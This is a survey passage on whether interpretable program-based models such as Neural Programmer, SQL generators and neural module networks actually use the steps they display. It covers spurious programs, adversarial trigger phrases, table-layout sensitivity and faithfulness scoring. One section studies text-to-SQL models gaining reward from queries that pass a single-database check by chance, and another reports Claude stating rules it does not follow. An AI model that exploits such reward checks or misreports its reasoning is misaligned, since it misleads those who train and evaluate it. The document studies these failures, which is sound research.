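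Two findings complicate comparing a model with a single true program. The correct group contained about 3,000 programs on average, so matching one written version is far too narrow a test when the programming language is rich. Also, some different programs give the same answer on every table the method can make. For example, reading the last row of the Olympic table gives the duration of the latest game whenever the years are sorted, and the method always leaves them sorted.

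### Keeping spurious programs from taking over

Someone has to provide new answers for altered tables. Other researchers have changed the training procedure so that spurious programs do less harm. Like Mou and colleagues, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016) addressed the slow start of REINFORCE in *Neural Symbolic Machines*, but without a distributed executor. For each question, they saved the best program that a wide search had found so far, preferring shorter ones, and gave it a fixed share of the probability during REINFORCE. They acknowledged that the saved program could be spurious. If someone was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth will correctly answer a question about the place of death.

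*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) explains why training tends to favor such spurious programs. The task was to follow instructions for changing a scene, for example by moving a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. The model sees the scene before and after the change but not the program. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right final scene. The model mostly explores programs it already considers likely. Short programs start out with far higher probabilities, and spurious programs vastly outnumber correct ones, so the model usually finds a spurious one first. The reward makes that program more likely, and the model then explores the alternatives even less.

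Their first remedy adds randomness to the search. The second spreads the reward more evenly. Normally, each successful program z pulls on the model in proportion to q(z), its current share of the probability among the successful programs. Guu and colleagues replace this weight with

q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

where the sum runs over all the successful programs. Suppose a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, and no others succeed. With β = 1, the ordinary rule, the spurious program gets 99% of the weight. With β = 0.25 it gets 76%, and with β = 0 the two get 50% each.

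On sequences of five instructions about people in a scene, changing β from 1 to 0 raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4%. On a task about rows of shapes, the same change lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%. Equal weights help when the model's probabilities for programs are misleading, but they also discard probabilities that are good. The researchers suggest raising β as training proceeds. In one training example, ordinary training gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that identified the man by his position in the row rather than his clothes. In the test, that model referred to people only by position, so the spurious programs had changed what it learned about language.

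Models don't always learn spurious programs, because they train on many examples. Guu and colleagues point out that the correct reading of "yellow hat" is the same in every example that mentions one, while accidental readings vary and may cancel out. This helps a model avoid reading "latest" as argmax(Duration). It helps less with ignoring the inner query, because that mistake is the same in every example and gives the right answer half the time.

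In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) run all the successful programs for a question on tables from other training examples, take the majority result on each table, and discard the programs that deviate from it too often. This requires no new annotated answers. In a manual check of 30 statements about pictures of blocks, using the same threshold as in training, 99.5% of the discarded programs were spurious, but 60% of the spurious programs survived. Accuracy on the Wikipedia table questions rose only from 44.5% to 44.8%. The majority result can also be wrong. For "There are 2 black blocks", it matched programs that check for at least two black blocks rather than exactly two.

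### The same problem in database queries

Language models now write queries in SQL, the standard database language. Researchers usually grade a query by comparing its results with those of a reference query on one database. They call this execution accuracy, but it corresponds to denotation accuracy on the Olympic tables, where execution accuracy requires the right steps. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generated a second database for each question and counted a query as correct only if its results matched the reference query's on both databases. Under this test, the scores of ten systems fell by 3 to 14 percentage points.

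*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) went further by using a formal method to search for any small database on which the two queries would return different results. The reported accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3–14.2%. But when the results differed, the human-written reference was often the wrong query. For a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level, all ten systems disagreed with the reference, whose filter had a coding error. The Olympic data avoids this problem because the software generates questions and programs together. With human-written questions, a mismatch with the "true" program may mean that the program is wrong.

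These lucky matches also affect training. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 32.8% of the rewards in a training run went to queries that a formal checker could distinguish from the reference. The rate didn't fall as the model improved. In one case, the query averaged the prices of individual items when it should have averaged order totals, and the results matched because each of the customer's orders contained one item. The researchers reduced the reward for such queries only from 1 to 0.8 because the checker isn't always reliable.

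Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, use a reward that tests the model's query on the original database and on altered copies the model cannot see. In a test with deliberately faulty queries, adding the copies cut the share that received full reward from 29.5% to 16.8%, without rejecting any of 2,847 correct queries. Yet a small model trained with a milder version of this reward, which gives partial credit, did no better on new questions of the same kind. Only 8.4% of its queries were correct on all the test databases, compared with 11.7% for the ordinary reward, though which reward did better varied between training runs. Rai and colleagues think the change had little effect because the two rewards differed on only 5–7% of the model's attempts.

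That is far below the 32.8% that Zhu and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. A formal checker flags a query if its result differs from the reference query's on any small database, even an odd one, while Rai and colleagues tested queries on a few realistic copies of the database. The amount of data also matters. In their retail databases, 29.2% of realistic faulty queries passed the ordinary check with 50 customers and 0.8% with 500, so a faulty query could easily pass by chance on a ten-row table.

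### No path around the steps

All these checks assume that the program produces the answer. Liu and colleagues meant to ensure this by requiring the answer to depend on the symbolic steps and allowing no connection to bypass them. They also argue against labelling the steps directly, because a network trained on separate labels for steps and answers may learn two separate tasks, in which case the steps don't explain the answer. If the network is rewarded only for the answer and can reach it only through the steps, it has to make the steps useful.

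The symbolic executor follows this rule. Its neural networks receive the question and the column names but not the cells, so they can't find the answer on their own, and the operators that read the cells only run the chosen program. Even when the lone executor chooses the wrong program by leaving out the inner query, that program is a faithful account of how it got the answer. A single accuracy figure can blur the difference between whether an interpretation describes what the model did and whether the model did what the question asked.

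The distributed executor breaks the rule, even after learning from the symbolic executor. Its field attention is nearly perfect in the published example, but every step also receives the question vector directly, and the last step scores each cell using the question and the cell's own contents. Some of the work can therefore happen outside the column choices. Comparisons between rows still have to pass through the earlier steps, which limits what the network can do this way. But the match between its attention and the true program does not show how much the answer depends on the columns it attends to.

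## Altering questions and tables to see what a model relies on

The Neural Programmer model answers a question about a table by choosing a short program and running it. As with Mou and colleagues' symbolic executor, a reader can see which steps produced the answer but not why the model chose them. To find out why, researchers have changed the question or the table and checked whether the program and the answer change as they should. The same tests work on language models, which usually answer without a program to read.

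### How Neural Programmer chooses a program

Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Programmer*, introduced the model and tried it on artificial tables. Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, adapted it to WikiTableQuestions, the questions about Wikipedia tables that Pasupat and Liang used in their work on spurious programs. The adapted version always takes four steps and has fifteen operators:

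| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| select | Selects the rows whose cell in the chosen column matches a phrase in the question |
| argmax, argmin | Keeps the selected row with the highest or lowest value |
| >, <, ≥, ≤ | Selects the rows whose value passes a comparison with a number in the question |
| most frequent entry | Selects the rows with the column's most common value |
| first, last | Keeps the top or bottom row of those selected |
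| previous, next | Moves the selection up or down by one row |
| count | Returns the number of selected rows |
| print | Returns the chosen column's cells in the selected rows |
| reset | Selects all rows again, and fills steps the program doesn't need |

At each step, a part of the network called the selector computes one set of probabilities for the operators and another for the columns. In the original version, the formulas are:

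α_op = softmax(U tanh(W_op[q; h]))

α_col = softmax(P tanh(W_col[q; h]))

Here q is the question vector and h summarizes the earlier choices. Each row of U stands for an operator and each row of P for a column name. The adapted version also receives a signal for every column that has a cell matching a phrase in the question.

During training, the model applies every operator to every column and mixes the results in proportion to their probabilities, which is known as soft selection. For the question about the game with the largest host country, if argmax has a probability of 0.7, first has 0.3, Area has 0.9 and Year has 0.1, then Beijing's row receives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Rio's row, which has the latest year, receives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Sydney's row is at the top of the table and receives 0.3, because first takes no column. If the next step prints Duration, Beijing's 25 has a probability of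 0.63, and gradient descent can raise it by making argmax and Area more probable. The model can therefore learn without first finding the whole program by chance. When the researchers tried discrete choices and REINFORCE instead, the model failed to learn.

At test time, the model switches to hard selection, using only the most probable operator and column at each step. After training on about 10,000 questions and answers, it got 34.2% of the test questions right, compared with 37.1% for a conventional semantic parser. A recurrent network without built-in operators got 8.9% right on a subset of the development questions.

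Some of the programs that Neelakantan and colleagues published are odd even though their answers are right. For "who had more silver medals, cuba or brazil?", the model ran argmax(nation), select(nation), argmax(silver), print(nation). The first step has no effect, because select ignores any earlier selection. For the team "listed previous to belgium", the model ran select(team), previous, first, print(team). The researchers acknowledge that this program is reliable only if a single row matches Belgium.

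### Tracing a choice back to the words

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, trained their own copy of Neural Programmer, which answered 33.5% of the validation questions correctly. They then measured how much each word of a question contributed to each choice of operator and column, using a method called integrated gradients:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

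F is the probability that the model makes a particular choice, such as *first* at the third step. The input x consists of the question's word embeddings, and x′ is an uninformative baseline, here an empty question about the same table. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves from the empty question to the real one, and the integral adds up the effect of each xᵢ along the way.

The gradient at the real question alone could be misleading. Suppose F(x) = min(1, 2x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. F has levelled off at the input, so its gradient there is 0, although x is responsible for the entire rise. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integrated gradient is 1. In general, the contributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline, and an input with no influence gets 0.

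For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer ran `reset`, `previous`, `first`, `print(nation)`. This gave the right answer only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. "Gold" contributed +0.98 to the choice of `first`, and an extra input that encodes matches between the question and the table contributed +1.96. "Most" contributed −0.62, and the other words contributed zero or less. The contributions total 0.99, so the question raised the probability of `first` from almost 0 to almost 1.

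Given an empty question, the model would have chosen `argmax` at this step and applied it to the total number of medals. Although the actual question asked for a maximum, it made the model switch from `argmax`, the correct operator, to `first`. The word "most" counted against `first`, but the other inputs outweighed it.

### Harmless changes that break the answer

These measurements suggested which changes would do damage, and Mudrakarta and colleagues tried them without retraining the model.

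| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Content-free words deleted | 28.5% |
| Tables altered | 23% |
| Four content-free phrases using trigger words | 3.3% |
| Two content-free phrases without trigger words | 27.1% |

The deleted words included "the", "at" and "is". In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered the "next" operator, and the model answered incorrectly without it. The researchers tested only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. The model got about 15% of them wrong after the deletions.

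The added phrases did more harm. "Not" is a trigger for next, last and argmin, so the researchers put "in not a lot of words" before or after the question. "If its all the same" contains "same", a trigger for next and most frequent entry. The 3.3% accuracy combines four such phrases in both positions, and seems to count a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly every time. The lowest accuracy for a single phrase in one position was 10.0%, with "in not a lot of words" at the end. Phrases like "please answer", whose words had little influence on the choice of operators, did much less harm, so the extra length was not the main problem.

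Mudrakarta and colleagues used the altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had made to expose spurious programs. They present this as a test of reliance on row order. But Pasupat and Liang's procedure keeps sorted columns sorted, so in a table sorted by gold medals, the `first` operation could still select the nation with the most. The fall to 23% may therefore understate how often the model relied on row order.

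The model could also answer many questions after much of their wording was removed. The researchers deleted every word except "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for matches with the table, but kept the separate matching signals. Accuracy was still more than half of the original.

### Programs that come from the table alone

Neural Programmer produces a program even when the question is empty, which Mudrakarta and colleagues call the table's default program. For 68 tables, mostly medal tallies, the default program was `reset`, `previous`, `argmax`, `print`. After `reset` selects all rows, `previous` drops the last one, which is useful if that row contains totals. But the model chose this program based on column names such as "rank", "gold" and "silver", so it could also drop the last row of a tally that had no totals.

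On average, 36.9% of the operators the model chose for real questions matched the table's default, and Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on the table. The figure is hard to judge without a comparison, because even a perfect model would often match the default by ending in print. In Neelakantan and colleagues' experiments, 69.3% of the programs with correct answers used print. If that share held here, print would account for about 17 of the 36.9 percentage points.

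The medal question is better evidence. The printed program accurately shows how the model got from the table to the answer, but the model did not choose the operation *first* because it means "most gold medals". A model can select a readable program for reasons unrelated to the program's meaning. Neural Programmer got 53% of its training questions right but only 34% of new ones. A model that overfits this much is likely to pick up accidental cues, so more data might have helped.

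A model can also get the right answer from the wrong cells. *Adversarial TableQA* (Cho, Amplayo and colleagues, 2018) tested Neural Programmer on baseball statistics, using questions for which the cells that each answer depends on were known. The model answered 32.4% of the questions correctly but selected the right set of cells for only 22.9%, so at least 29% of its right answers came from wrong cells. Yet changing table values that should not affect the answers lowered accuracy only to 31.2%. The change affected just 12% of the test set, and a model that selects the wrong cells can easily still give the right answer after one particular change. Passing such a test is therefore much weaker evidence about which cells a model relies on than failing it.

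Cho and colleagues also built a model and trained it on labels for the correct cells as well as the answers. Adding the cell labels roughly doubled the share of questions for which the model selected exactly the right cells, and raised its answer accuracy by a relative 47%. This more specific training signal helped substantially, as column labels did for Neural Enquirer.

### Row by row or column by column

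A language model receives a table as a sequence of text, and the same table can be written out in different ways. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice. Their questions gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, which is a select followed by a print. Every table had 256 cells, in one of five shapes from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. They used 300 tables of each shape and wrote each one out both row by row, with the column names listed once at the top, and column by column, with each name directly before its values.

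The experiment tested two Qwen models and Phi-3.5 Mini, all small open models. The row layout was better by 42 to 54 percentage points on the tallest tables, and the column layout was better by 35 to 59 points on the widest ones. The cells, questions and answers were identical within each pair, so the layout must have caused the difference.

Because every value in a table was unique, the researchers could trace a wrong answer to its cell and check whether it came from the right row or the right column. These are the results for Qwen Coder in its two difficult conditions:

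| Table and layout | Right row | Right column | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows, 64 columns, row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 64 rows, 4 columns, column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

A cell picked at random would be right 25% of the time on the shorter dimension and 1.6% of the time on the longer one. The model usually kept the row in one layout and the column in the other, which is far from random guessing.

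Tracing errors in this way can rule out simple explanations. If the model just copied a number near the one in the question, it would tend to stay in the correct row in the row layout. In the column layout, however, that number's neighbours are in the wrong column, and the model usually answered from the correct one, so it must have used the name of the requested column.

The position of the names strongly affects the score. In a separate experiment with 16 table shapes, the column layout scored 36.4% with each name beside its values but only 6.0% with all the names at the top. Ma and colleagues conclude that models recover a relation more reliably when the text keeps its parts together. This is supported by a test without tables, in which Qwen Coder had to find the one value that two groups shared in a list of labelled values. With 16 values per group, its accuracy was 33% when each group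 was in one block and 11% when the groups were fully interleaved.

### Shuffled, damaged and counterfactual tables

Larger models are also sensitive to layout. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the rows and columns of tables from WikiTableQuestions and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. One random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's average score from 0.95 to 0.78 and Gemini 2.5's from 0.88 to 0.68. Reversing the columns lowered scores more than reversing the rows. *MMTU* (2025), a broad benchmark of table tasks, also found a larger drop from shuffling columns than from shuffling rows.

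An SQL query for the highest value in a column returns the same result in any row order, so these failures are evidence against the idea that the models execute such a query. However, some of the decline may come from questions whose answers do depend on row order. Dong and colleagues removed such questions, 3.0% of the set, after searching for keywords such as "first", "last" and "top", but this search could miss a question about the team "listed previous to" Belgium.

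A model can still depend on the order of a table's rows and columns when it receives the table's structure separately. *RoTA* (2026) describes a language model that receives an encoding of the structure alongside the text. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the text and left the encoding unchanged, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 57.3%, and only 55% of the answers stayed the same. Accuracy alone misses much of this instability, because it doesn't change when a model replaces one wrong answer with another.

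*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 506 questions about tables with errors that a person could repair, such as an "S" in place of a 5 or a column that has slipped down relative to the others. Even with the table in the prompt and the ability to run code, the damage lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 87.6% to 78.9% and GPT-5.4's from 84.0% to 65.0%. A warning about possible errors raised the scores to 84.5% and 74.1%, so part of the problem was that the models didn't look for errors unprompted. These failures are a practical weakness, but they aren't evidence against a symbolic interpretation, because a database query would also read the wrong cell from a column that had slipped.

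A language model may also know the answer without the table. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, changed facts in a football database, such as players' citizenship and clubs' stadiums, and asked 214 matching questions about the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4 Mini answered every simple lookup correctly in both. On questions that required joining tables, its accuracy fell from 94.9% with the original database to 84.8% with the altered one. On those that also required steps like ordering or comparing records, it fell from 77.0% to 58.1%.

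Wang and Liu think models rely on memory when the reasoning gets harder. They read the explanations for the changed answers and often found real-world facts in place of the table's values. They have not yet checked systematically whether the wrong answers match the original database, which would distinguish recalled facts from ordinary mistakes. If they are right, tests on familiar facts overstate how well a model executes queries, much as a table sorted by gold medals made Neural Programmer look better than it was.

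### Different procedures with the same behaviour

A single harmless change that alters an answer shows that a model depends on something it should ignore, but not which internal steps produced either answer. In Ma and colleagues' lookup task, a model could find the row first, the column first, or both at once. Any of these procedures could pick the wrong column in a wide table, and the researchers say that they "identify no mechanism". With Neural Programmer, one can at least read the program before and after the change. Finding the steps in an ordinary language model requires experiments on its internal states.

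Even if a model's answers closely match a procedure's over many inputs, this may not show which procedure the model uses. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 points with two coordinates and a class label, and asked it to classify a grid of new points. Across 20 such tasks, its answers agreed with those of a Gaussian process, a statistical method that combines information from many labelled points, on 91.6% of the grid. They agreed with a method that copies the label of the nearest point on 91.0%. Such a small gap is weak evidence that the model uses one of these algorithms rather than the other. On the main benchmark, whose tables mostly had more columns, none of 252 standard classifiers agreed with the model on more than 64.8% of predictions.

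Asking the model for its rule did not settle the question either. In 14 of the 20 tasks, the rule Claude stated did not match the data, yet in four of those Claude's predictions were mostly right. A language model can state a rule without following it, unlike Neural Programmer, which has to run the program it displays.

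## Scoring each module's output against human annotation

Neural Programmer's operators are ordinary code, so its argmax always finds the highest value. In a neural module network, each operator is instead a small neural network, called a module. Designers name each module after the operation they want it to perform, such as `find`, `filter` or `count`, but it may learn to do something else during training. Researchers have therefore asked people to annotate what each module should output for a given question, and scored trained modules against these annotations.

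### A program built from small networks

Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2016 to answer questions about images. A parser translates each question into a tree-shaped program, and an executor connects the modules to match that tree, so every question has its own network. According to the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), the original version used a ready-made language parser to determine the tree. Later versions learned to predict the tree.

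For example, the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) counts the black dogs in a picture. In the version that Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, an object detector first proposes 36 boxes that may contain objects. `find` gives each box a probability of containing a dog, `filter` multiplies these probabilities by its own scores for "black", and `count` turns the results into a number. With one black dog and one brown dog, the program can reach the right count in two ways:

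| Module | Black dog | Brown dog | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find`, as intended | 1 | 1 | |
| `filter`, as intended | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `find`, doing the work of `filter` | 1 | 0 | |
| `filter`, passing everything on | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is 1 either way, so training on answers does not favor the intended version. The program passes only the word "dogs" to `find`, but a transformer has already processed the whole sentence, so its vector for "dogs" may contain information about "black".

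This shortcut is riskier when a program uses `find[dogs]` twice. For "All the dogs are black", the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. If `find` returned only the black dog, both counts would be 1 and the network would wrongly answer "true". In Subramanian and colleagues' example of this sentence, the basic network missed one dog and still answered "false", presumably because another module made up for the mistake.

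### Two measures of agreement

Subramanian and colleagues collected annotations for two datasets. In NLVR2, a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should output. DROP contains questions about text passages, many of which summarize football games. For 215 of these questions, annotators marked the words that each module should select. The researchers scored the modules using the correct programs, so a parser's mistakes could not affect the results.

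In the image network, a module selects every box to which it gives a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if it overlaps enough with an annotated one: the area they share must be more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found. The two are combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

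If `find` returns the black dog but not the brown one, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The final score is the average over all examples. The detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object, so even perfect modules would average only 0.89.

Modules in the text network distribute a total probability of one over the words of the passage. Their score is

−Σᵢ log pᵢ

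where pᵢ is the probability that the module gives to the i-th annotated phrase. Lower scores are better. Suppose a passage mentions three touchdowns and `find[touchdown]` should return them all. Equal shares give a score of 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3, which is the best possible. A module that puts 98% on the longest touchdown and 1% on each of the others scores 9.2. Because the best possible score depends on the number of phrases, these figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging one model by itself.

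Subramanian and colleagues call their measure module-wise faithfulness, but it measures only how well each module's output agrees with what people expect from the module's name. It doesn't show whether later modules use that output.

### What affects the image modules

The image network also received the correct program for every training sentence, and its only training signal was whether the sentence was true. The table shows the results for different designs.

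| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` that also handles overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with context removed from word vectors | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained modules instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

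The flexible `count` module almost matched the transformer without modules, but a score of 0.11 is much too low to be explained only by `find` doing the work of `filter`. Across the pooled boxes from all examples, only about one in fourteen selected boxes was correct. In one example, `find` produced meaningless probabilities for most boxes, but `count` still returned the right number, three.

This `count` module receives the boxes' visual features along with their probabilities, and processes them with two small networks. It can therefore recognize objects itself, so training does little to make the earlier modules recognize them. A module that only adds up the probabilities can't recognize objects, so if the total is too low, training can correct it only by making earlier modules raise the probability of some box. But a plain sum counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts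 twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The third design corrects for overlap and low probabilities with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to visual features. It recovered some of the lost accuracy without lowering the faithfulness score.

Liu and colleagues' rule against connections that bypass the readable steps would predict this result, since the visual features are such a connection. But removing that connection raised the score only to 0.28.

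Information can also leak through context in the word vectors. In one case, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because its vector also reflected the word "eating" and the llamas weren't eating. Before the transformer processed the sentence, the researchers blanked out all words except those meant for the module. This raised faithfulness by 0.05 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

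They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset of questions about images, annotated with the boxes that contain the objects. This raised faithfulness by 0.08 without lowering accuracy. Together, the two changes added 0.19, more than the sum of their separate effects. One plausible reason is that a module can't easily go back to finding only black dogs if it receives no information that the sentence mentions "black".

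The best score, 0.47, is only about half the maximum the boxes allow, and some of the shortfall may come from the measurement. The best network's `find` scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.22 on rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 on safety pins. People also find it hard to draw a box around things like water and grass. The averaging method affects the gap between networks. Scoring each use of a module separately gives the network with the flexible `count` 0.39 instead of 0.11, and the best one 0.55 instead of 0.47. The best network scored highest under every method tried.

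### What affects the text modules

The text network has to predict its own programs. In some versions, the researchers supplied correct programs for 4,000 training questions. The answer score in this table gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Text network | Answer score | Disagreement with annotation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with a bypass module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
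| No program labels, without the bypass module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Program labels only | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Program labels, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Program labels and labels for module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The bypass module, extract-answer, predicts the answer directly from the passage. It helps with questions the other modules can't express, which explains its better answer score. But whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training, and the shared language encoder learns to do the reasoning internally.

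Labels for module outputs reduced disagreement from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019), which introduced most of these modules, describes the simple rules that produced these crude labels for 5% of the questions. For a question about the longest touchdown, the rule locates every "touchdown" in the passage and takes the number closest to each as its length. Without such labels, training on a question like "how many yards was the shortest goal?" rewards the number-finding module for returning only the shortest goal.

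The effect of removing the sorting and comparison modules is less clear. Without a module that picks the highest number, `find` has to pick the longest touchdown, so one would expect its output to get worse. Subramanian and colleagues report that faithfulness deteriorated to 8.4, which is worse than the 6.5 of the network with output labels but better than the 11.2 of the network with program labels only. The result supports their argument only if the network without sorting modules also had output labels.

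### Using related questions in place of labels

The network can also learn correct module outputs without any labels for them. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, made use of the fact that different questions often share a step. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both begin with find[field goal]. The researchers added a term to the training objective that penalizes the difference between the two outputs:

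KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) + KL(p₂ ‖ p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that `find` assigns to the passage's words for each question, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if p₁ and p₂ are identical. The term doesn't specify which words are correct. The paired question doesn't need a known answer, so the researchers could generate questions such as "What were the field goals?" automatically.

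With this change, disagreement with the annotations fell from 46.3 to 13.0 and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5. (These scores use a different scale from the earlier ones, since 46.3 is higher than the score of any single type of module in the same network.)

A smaller experiment with only three types of question shows why the pairing works:

| Types of question paired | Longest/shortest: answer score | Counting: answer score | Disagreement |
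|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Without pairing, `find` located the longest or shortest goal directly. This worked well for questions about those goals but hurt performance on counting questions, which need all the goals. Pairing only the longest-goal and counting questions hardly reduced disagreement, because `find` could satisfy the new term by returning the longest goal for both. When all three types are paired, no single goal works for every question, so returning all the goals becomes the easiest way to be consistent. The variety of questions that share a module therefore affects how readable its output becomes, even if the architecture stays the same.

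### Do faithful modules generalize better?

Subramanian and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether networks that perform the intended steps more faithfully also generalize better to new combinations of those steps. For images, they tested three networks on programs longer than any in training, on programs with at least two filters after training with at most one, and on programs that combined `filter` with a module for relations after training in which the two never appeared together. The least faithful network tended to generalize best.

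For text, the network was trained on questions that required a maximum or "greater than", and tested on questions that required a minimum or "less than". Labels for module outputs raised the answer score on the new operations from 32.3 to 78.3. The network was given the correct programs in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the modules.

The difference between the tests may explain the conflict. In the text test, if `find` has learned the shortcut of returning only the longest touchdown, the minimum module has just one touchdown to choose from, and the answer will be wrong. In the image tests, the same kinds of modules appear in longer or new combinations, and a flexible `count` can still compensate for poor inputs. The image networks also differed in how well `count` worked, and even the most faithful one scored only 0.47, so these tests could not show how a network with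 fully correct modules would generalize.

Gupta and colleagues found further support on text questions. Pairing raised the answer score from 29.5 to 47.2 on questions with new kinds of arithmetic, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that filter before taking a maximum or minimum. When the researchers supplied the correct programs, the scores were 54.7 and 71.5, so some of the remaining errors came from the parser. The test sets were small, and the advantage over a network without modules was statistically significant only with the supplied programs.

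*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified version of the problem mathematically. The networks are linear, and each object in the data has a few reusable features, such as color and size, plus a position unique to it. A network can produce the correct output from either the features or the position. With eight objects and three features, a network that learns only from the features has a 91% chance of having enough information after seeing four random objects, whereas one that relies on position must see all eight. Under ordinary training, networks without modules used a mix of features and position. Modular networks learned a fully general solution only if their modules exactly separated the reusable features from the rest.

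### Learning how to connect the modules

In the experiments so far, people decided how to connect the modules or gave the parser examples. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network can learn good connections from answers alone. Each image contains five letters or digits, and the questions are about their relative positions, such as "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training data pairs each left-hand character with only one right-hand character, which leaves 144 questions. The test uses all the other pairs.

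The network has three modules with the same internal structure. In the tree layout, one module receives the image and the first character, another receives the image and the second, and the third combines their outputs using the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next. On the hardest version, the tree made almost no mistakes and the chain did little better than guessing. The chain had no trouble when training covered every pair, so it could represent a solution.

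The researchers then let training adjust the probability of the tree, with the chain as the only alternative. These are the averages of five runs on the hardest version:

| Type of module | Tree probability before | Tree probability after | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
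| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

In a "residual" module, the question words determine all the weights. A "find" module uses the same weights for every question, and the words only scale its activations. Networks that started with a low probability for the tree never adopted it in the hardest version. When each character had 18 partners, three of five residual networks adopted it, so more varied data helped.

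The residual networks that started at 0.5 answered over 98% of the test questions correctly without settling on a layout. When the researchers tested the layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The mixture did well because the chain's answers were close to random, so the tree's mostly correct answers outweighed them. High accuracy on new questions therefore did not show that the network had settled on one readable structure.

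In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but let all three modules learn which words to attend to. The average error was 27.2% when each character had one partner in the training data, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with eighteen. With one partner, the networks that generalized were mostly those whose two lower modules focused on different characters, but with two, many generalized despite blurred attention. Readable attention was closely linked to generalization with one partner, and much less so with two. Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that learned connections may need additional constraints to produce systematic solutions.

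### The same problem in newer systems

Some recent systems train neural networks to recognize symbols, which a fixed program then processes. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained this way with large general-purpose models prompted to recognize the same symbols. Among the problems that only the trained networks got right, those networks had recognized the correct symbols in 14% of questions about simple 3D scenes and 0% of questions about family relationships. In one case, the network output a made-up fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and the program derived the right answer from it. These percentages leave out problems that both systems solved, so they don't measure how often the trained networks were unfaithful overall.

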